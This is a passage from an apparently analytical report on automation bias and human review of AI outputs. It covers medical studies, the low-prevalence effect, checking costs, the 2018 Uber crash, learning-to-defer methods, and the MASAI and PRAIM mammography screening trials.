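|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians finished with 608 correct answers, so this was augmentation but not complementarity. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right (64.3%), and kept their own in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right (64.6%). The 31 CORA errors they corrected did not make up for the 61 correct answers they rejected. In six other cases, the physician first agreed with CORA on the right answer, then abandoned it.

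The two rates are almost equal overall, but the balance between trust and doubt looks very different when the decisions are separated by how the physicians rated the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when only CORA was right | Kept own answer when only the physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
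| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer were much more likely to switch to that answer, whether it was right or wrong. In 15 of the 17 cases where they gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, they had judged the suggestion's citation supportive. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and readers may mistake the match in subject for proof.

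The citations were still a reasonable guide. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting citation, and 65.8% when they did not. But physicians were too quick to reject answers that lacked support. Even when they disagreed with CORA and saw no support, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. The 92% retention rate is less impressive than it looks, since these physicians mostly kept their first answer, rejecting 33 correct suggestions along with 23 wrong ones.

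Only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, so those percentages are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The experiment did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so second thoughts may account for part of the gain. The language model was Llama 4 Scout, chosen because a hospital could run it on its own computers. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93% on the larger set of questions from which these came, so using GPT-5 would have left the physicians fewer errors to correct.

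Showing reviewers other kinds of evidence has not reliably protected them from misleading AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

### Errors of commission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines an *error of commission* as following incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Working systems make relatively few errors, so researchers often study errors of commission by planting wrong suggestions.

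In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results.

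| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they combine any help from the right suggestions with the harm from the wrong ones. The experiment used no real AI system, wrong suggestions were far more common than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but does not measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

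The effect may have little to do with AI itself. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way, even doctors trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in 2025 and published in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half received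 unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Independent physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if reasoning scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was probably nearer 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the effect.

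### Contrary outcomes

Doctors who follow bad advice might at least learn from the results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

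In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end of each experiment, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group of patients. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

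| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and rated the drug as more effective for them, even though the outcomes they saw contradicted the labels. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability had no measurable effect on how often they treated each group.

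By following the AI's labels, the physicians may have produced what looked like evidence for them. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 of the others, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but someone who remembers recoveries rather than rates will recall more of them in the group the AI favoured. In the second experiment, the corresponding numbers of recoveries were about 16 and 8.

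Vinas and colleagues note that deferring to the AI was a defensible strategy. The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what they learned from the AI and the outcomes, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But this does not justify their final ratings, because by then they had all the evidence they needed. No group received labels from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that labels from an AI are harder to unlearn than labels from a person. People make much the same mistake without AI when they credit a useless treatment for the many natural recoveries that follow it.

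### Experience

Experienced radiologists resisted the planted suggestions better in the mammography experiment, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time. Experience gave stronger protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, the least experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition.

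The weighing model predicts this for someone whose own evidence is stronger. An expert who can recognise a harmless variation in an artery starts with high odds against an aneurysm, so the same false alarm changes her conclusion less. But a reader who ignored every AI suggestion would also be unaffected by false alarms. To know whether experts are better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones or just give the AI less weight, researchers also have to measure how often experts adopt correct suggestions.

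Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the program. About 48% of them improved with it. How well they judged their own accuracy was a better predictor. This also fits the weighing model, since a reviewer has to know how good her own evidence is before she can compare it with the machine's.

Experience with AI, as distinct from experience in the task, seems to offer little protection against inaccurate predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged cases on which the AI was inaccurate. Accuracy fell from 64% alone to 55% with the AI's predictions among clinicians who had used AI before, and from 65% to 55% among those who had not. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they show no sign that prior use helped.

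### Planted errors and natural errors

The planted-error experiments used error rates far above those of most working systems. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammograms and half of the Pakistani cases, and the labels in the invented-drug experiments carried no information. Such studies can estimate how often people keep a right answer when the machine is wrong, but not how many patients would suffer, because that also depends on how often the machine errs. Suppose a reader working alone would be right in 80% of the cases the machine gets wrong, but gives up 60% of those right answers when she sees its suggestion. Over 100 cases, she would lose about 14 correct answers if the machine errs in 30 of them and about one if it errs in two.

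Her retention rate might also change. The frequent errors in the experiments might make people wary, in which case the experiments understate over-reliance on a more accurate machine. What participants believe about the error rate matters too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with advice from an AI that was consistently wrong on one type of sample. In the first phase, people told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples. Those who had read that the AI was 80% correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read the equivalent statement that it was 20% wrong misclassified 13%. Neither statement changed performance when the advice was right.

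Trials with naturally occurring errors have much more favourable results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. They corrected a diagnosis they had got wrong alone in 477 cases (9.1%) and did worse than before in 32 (0.6%), a ratio of about 15 to 1. Only 12 diagnoses (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the harm figure is low largely because the model was accurate, and it could have been this low even if the pathologists had accepted most of the model's errors.

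Researchers need a large sample of AI errors to measure how reviewers respond to them. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, yet Chanda and colleagues had only 48 cases in which a physician started with the right answer and CORA suggested a wrong one. If a system errs in 1% of cases, researchers would need about 10,000 readings to observe 100 errors, and the reviewer would have started with the right answer in only some of those.

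## Why reviewers miss errors when the machine is usually right

A machine that makes fewer errors leaves reviewers fewer to catch, but it may also make them more likely to miss each one.

| | Old program | Better program |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Errors in 10,000 outputs | 200 | 100 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 60 |

The new program, though better, leaves 20 more errors in the final results than the old one. The reviewer would have to catch 60% of the new program's errors to match the old total.

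Most misses of this kind are errors of omission, in which the reviewer never forms her own answer to compare with the machine's. Her attention may have faded during a long session, she may have stopped expecting errors because they are so rare, or she may have decided that looking for them isn't worth the time.

### Attention in long sessions

People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from vigilance experiments in which the signals were brief, so anyone who looked away missed them for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist whose mind drifts can look again, so the classic experiments apply more directly to an operator watching a control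 panel.

Tiredness and boredom are only part of the explanation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

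People can watch a machine for half an hour if they have nothing else to do. They neglect it when other work competes for their attention and the machine behaves so steadily that they have no new reason to check it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for a similar decline among people reviewing AI-written code. Their approval rate followed a steady trend with no sudden break, which fits gradual habituation, but the expected deterioration in the language of their reviews did not appear. The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved.

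### Rare errors

Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect of rarity on visual search in 2005, using artificial baggage scans. People missed 7% of targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments showed the same pattern with letters, road hazards and medical images.

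According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets become rare, people answer "absent" sooner, look at fewer objects and are less willing to answer "present". Their reluctance to answer "present" is partly reasonable. Suppose a suspicious shape is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags contain weapons, a bag with that shape has a 91% chance of containing one. If only 1% do, the chance is 9%. But better reasoning about the shape cannot help a screener who never looked at it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence among 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

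Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. The hospital's readers missed a much larger share of the cancers in routine work than the six did in the session, where half the cases had cancer. The six may also have tried harder because they knew it was a study.

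The rare-target effect alone is probably too weak to produce the reversal in the opening example. In 10,000 of Wolfe's searches at 50% prevalence, people would miss 7% of 5,000 targets, or 350. At 1% prevalence, they would miss 30% of 100, or 30. Total misses fall because the number of targets drops fiftyfold while the share missed rises only about fourfold. In the opening example, the share missed triples when the number of errors merely halves, so something else would have to make the reviewer less careful.

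### The cost of checking

A reviewer may check less because she has worked out that checking is seldom worth the time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes, and an error that escapes results in the loss of ten hours, or 600 minutes. If the draft contains an error with probability *q*, a full check saves 600*q* minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if *q* exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%.

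At an error rate of 3%, the full check takes 27 minutes and saves 18. A single lookup would still be worthwhile, because it would take three minutes and save nearly six. In the paper's tests, one lookup caught about a third of the errors.

Checking less because the machine is usually right makes sense only if the reviewer knows the error rate and considers all the harm a mistake could do. A doctor with forty AI-drafted discharge letters to sign saves time by skimming them, but her patients bear most of the risk. She may also be trusting the program because an older version did well, or because it did well on easier cases.

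In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, described making such trade-offs. They said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some chose to check less, while others didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. These shortcuts save a lot of reading, but they fail when the tests don't cover the error.

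### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua argued in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because it gives people less reason to make an effort. In the paper's model, a recruiter can either follow the AI's recommendation without effort or work to find the right answer for certain. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort of checking reduces that to 0.8. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 on average, so she checks and gets every decision right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she follows it. She is better off than with the weaker AI, but she now gets 15% of decisions wrong, which is worse for her employer.

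To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and the recruiters had to pick out those whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. They were randomly assigned to receive either no AI advice or advice from an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and were told how accurate it was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the remaining 32, and the results are based on those 32. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

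| AI advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Accuracy score including confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Perfect | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The figures for the three AI groups adjust for differences between the recruiters. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with none. The difference seems to come more from a visibly flawed AI making recruiters work harder than from a good one making them less careful. The number of clicks, another measure of effort, hardly differed.

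The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on the score that includes their confidence, and that result is borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI that was right 85% of the time would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points if it had worked alone. The recruiters' main problem was that they relied on the AI too little. Even those with the perfect AI, who had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, got 15% of their decisions wrong. In the model, anyone who makes the effort finds the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Extra effort from reviewers like these may do little to correct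 an AI that is right 85% of the time.

The instructions also described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some". Collins suspects that this wording had more influence than the percentages, and expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy.

Harvard's HBS AI Institute revisited the experiment in 2026 as foundational research for AI agents. The closest test with a current model, in *Counting the Bandages*, had no human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When its instructions said the rate was only 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. This confirms the incentive to check less when errors seem rare for an AI reviewer given explicit prices, but doesn't show how strongly people respond to it.

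### False alarms

People can also learn to ignore a machine that warns them too often. Suppose 0.5% of parts have a defect, and a program that checks for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 parts, it flags 45 of the 50 defective ones and about 498 of the 9,950 sound ones, so an inspector sees about eleven false alarms for every real one.

An inspector who dismissed every alarm would be right about 92% of them and would miss every defect the program had found. People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. This form of under-reliance can make a more sensitive alarm less useful. Suppose the inspector is tired of false alarms and investigates a random half of all alarms. She would find 22 or 23 of the 50 defects. A stricter setting might lower the program's sensitivity to 80% but raise its specificity to 99%,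 producing about 140 alarms instead of 543, of which 29% would be true. If she investigated 90% of these alarms, she would find 36 defects. The gain depends on how far her trust recovers, which the program's accuracy figures don't measure.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Engineers worried about false alarms may design the machine to hold back and rely on a person to act. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

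The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at this point, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take over.

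The operator was looking down towards her phone, as she had for nearly a third of the trip. Her account was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency and also blamed Uber's supervision. About five months earlier, the company had removed the second operator from its test cars, leaving one person to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

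The show was streaming throughout the trip, so attention fading during the drive does not explain the distraction, even though the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, close to the 20 minutes after which complacency appeared in the 1993 experiment. Misconduct and confidence built up on earlier trips are better explanations, and they could both have contributed. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

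### Shorter shifts and fewer tasks

Before the crash, Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours and required a break after four and a half. It later cut the limit to four hours per shift, with a break after two. These rules may prevent exhaustion, but the operator in Tempe had spent only about 45 minutes of her shift driving. In the 1993 experiment, monitoring deteriorated well within two hours.

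Rotating people every 20 minutes would match that result better. But each newcomer needs time to learn what the process is doing, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. Rotation also leaves errors just as rare and checking just as laborious.

Removing competing tasks has more direct support, since the participants in the 1993 study monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Uber brought back the second operator, who records events and keeps an extra lookout while the person in the driver's seat only watches the road. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system would catch a driver watching a phone but not one looking at the road while thinking about something else. In computer work, activity is an equally poor guide to how closely someone is checking. *Looks Fine to Me* found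 that users could stay busy with an agent while checking only whether it had finished or whether its output looked plausible.

### Planted errors

Airports in many countries test their screeners with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system displays a message saying that it was a test. Managers use the results to track each screener's performance and order retraining where necessary.

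In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Fifty students searched for a letter T among L-shapes in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. In another round, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among the 250. Each extra trial contained a T and was followed by feedback. The students found more of the real Ts in that round, and false alarms stayed rare.

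Further experiments suggested that the planted trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone could not explain the benefit. When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily towards shapes resembling the planted target, but did not inspect more items.

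Planted errors therefore have to resemble real ones. A school could plant wrong marks of a kind its marking program is known to produce, but these might not help teachers notice a new kind of mistake after an update. The number of planted errors matters too. The 50 planted trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, which took one planted trial for every five real ones. At that ratio, checking 10,000 outputs that contain 100 errors would require 2,000 extra reviews.

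Results elsewhere are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the search task, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, which Becker's planted trials did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, though they might still help where only one person does. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for rare targets improved their detection, but prevalence had a stronger effect than pay.

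The case for planted errors is stronger when the aim is to measure a reviewer's performance. Planting 50 errors among 10,000 outputs would raise the error rate only from 1% to about 1.5%, probably too little to change what she expects. If she caught 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for her sensitivity to errors of that kind would be about 67% to 89%, narrow enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 40%. To get the same information from natural errors, someone would need to know the right answers to about 5,000 outputs.

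## Deciding which cases the machine handles alone

A teacher who checks 10,000 proposed marks to find 100 mistakes spends nearly all her time on marks that are already correct. With routing, the school decides in advance which essays need a person and accepts the program's marks for the rest.

The basic rule is to send each case to whichever side has the lower expected cost, counting human time as well as errors. Suppose an error costs *c*, a person's time on one case costs *t*, and the person and the machine are right with probabilities *h* and *m*. The expected cost is *c*(1 − *h*) + *t* for the person and *c*(1 − *m*) for the machine, so the person should take the case only if

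*h* − *m* > *t*/*c*.

In the following example, the machine is confident about 700 cases out of 1,000.

| | Cases | Machine right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine confident | 700 | 686 (98%) | 630 (90%) |
| Machine not confident | 300 | 195 (65%) | 255 (85%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 881 | 885 |

If the machine keeps the 700 cases and people take the other 300, the total is 686 + 255 = 941. That is far better than either would do alone, and people handle less than a third of the cases.

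Whether the 300 cases are worth people's time depends on the stakes. People are 20 percentage points more accurate than the machine on these cases, so they prevent one error for every five cases they handle. At six minutes a case, preventing an error takes half an hour. A school might spend that time on a final exam but not on weekly homework.

The machine gets only 14 of the 700 confident cases wrong, so having people check those cases too could easily add more errors than it removes. In their study of chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues likewise favour giving most cases to either the person or the machine.

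### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

The simplest way to route cases is to set a confidence threshold. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, proved in 1970 that if handing over a case carries a fixed penalty, the machine should do so whenever its probability of error exceeds that penalty divided by the penalty for an error.

Screening researchers have tried the same idea with two thresholds. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study in which Dembrower and colleagues applied software to past mammograms from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 without. No radiologist would read an examination that scored below the lower threshold. If an examination scored above the upper threshold but two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious in it, the woman would get further tests, such as an MRI. The results suggested the software could halve the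 radiologists' work and find many cancers they had missed.

A threshold on the machine's confidence doesn't account for how accurate the person is. A machine that is 70% sure should keep a case if the person would be right 60% of the time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) addressed this in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced *learning to defer*. They trained the model on the human decision-maker's past answers as well as the correct ones, so that it would learn to hand over the cases the person is more likely to get right.

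Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a standard classification problem by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among the ordinary answers and "defer", and for each past case it incurs the penalty

−log(share for the correct answer) − *e* × log(share for "defer"),

where *e* is 1 if the human expert was right and 0 if not. With enough data, the shares that minimise the penalty are proportional to the chance that each answer is correct and the chance that the expert is right. Suppose a certain kind of scan shows disease 70% of the time and the expert is right about 85% of such scans. The shares for "disease", "no disease" and "defer" are then in the ratio 70:30:85, or about 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the expert gets the scan.

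CoDoC, a clinical system that Dvijotham and colleagues at Google presented in 2023, leaves the diagnostic software unchanged. It learns the ranges of scores where clinicians do better than the software, using only the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These results were calculated from old records, so no clinician worked with the altered mix of cases.

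Later methods don't assume a single, fixed expert. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adapts to an unfamiliar expert using a small sample of that person's answers. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also selects how many experts to consult on each case, much as a screening programme chooses between one reader and two. All these methods need records of how people perform on each kind of case, which many workplaces don't keep.

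### What makes routing fail

Routing beats people alone in this example because the machine is right on 98% of the cases it is confident about. If it is overconfident and gets only 85% of them right, routing yields 595 + 255 = 850 correct answers, 35 fewer than people would get alone. Routing breaks even when the machine gets 90% of them right. With the machine at 98%, people's accuracy on the other 300 cases can fall much further, from 85% to about 66%, before routing does worse than people alone.

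A well-calibrated machine can become overconfident when the cases change. A camera system trained on one supplier's castings may confidently pass defective parts from another. A new population can also change how many cases fall on each side of a threshold, even if accuracy stays the same. The developers of the software in the MASAI trial had set it to put about a tenth of examinations in its highest risk group, but only 7.2% of examinations in the trial were in that group.

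The human readers also change as experienced ones retire and new ones arrive, but a rule based on last year's records keeps sending them the same kinds of cases. These changes are at least visible in the cases people handle, unlike mistakes in the cases the machine settles alone.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

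The radiologists could see the score from the start, so its use was machine-first. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading, which made the use of the marks human-first. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores so that radiologists would know how common cancer was in each group, and would therefore raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones.

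| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. There were fewer readings because the system routed some scans to one reader instead of two. This routing probably doesn't explain the extra cancers, since removing a second reader would help find them only if radiologists took more care when they knew nobody else would look. The AI's marks and the scores shown to radiologists are more likely causes, but the trial did not test them separately.

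The radiologists had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of the software's scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

#### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

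This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. If the standard rate is 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, the confidence interval corresponds to a rate of between 114 and 208 with AI. The result makes a large increase unlikely but does not show a decrease, because the data are also compatible with no change or a modest rise (*p* = 0.41).

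ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on material from the journal, presented the 12% difference as a reduction the trial had found. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it a clinically relevant improvement. The 12% difference is the best single estimate, but chance could easily have produced it.

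The choice of margin is a value judgement. Choosing a 20% margin means accepting up to 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for the other benefits. Ruling out a 5% increase would require a much larger trial.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5% (*p* = 0.031), has firmer statistical support but is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found in the next round, which would mean earlier treatment. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of *in situ* cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue), which is the most likely to be harmless. Results from later screening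 rounds should help to settle the question.

The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the results provide little evidence about screening without a radiologist. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method.

### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) was larger but not randomised. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose for each case whether to use a viewer with AI. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used that viewer.

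The software, from the company Vara, used two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" and applied a *safety net* to the most suspicious 1.5%. It made no suggestion about the examinations in between. The safety net gave a warning only after a radiologist using the viewer had cleared the examination. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

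After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. Much of this increase comes from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious cases. Correcting for this is reasonable, and the result held under several alternative methods, but randomisation would have avoided the problem.

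PRAIM also shows what radiologists add by reading scans that the software classifies as normal. The AI group included 154,891 such examinations. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. For each cancer found, each of the two readers spent about 84 hours, at the average of 39 seconds per examination, and 94 women without cancer were recalled. A programme has to decide whether one earlier diagnosis justifies those recalls and that reading time, which the radiologists could use for other work.

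Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Compared with the control group, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

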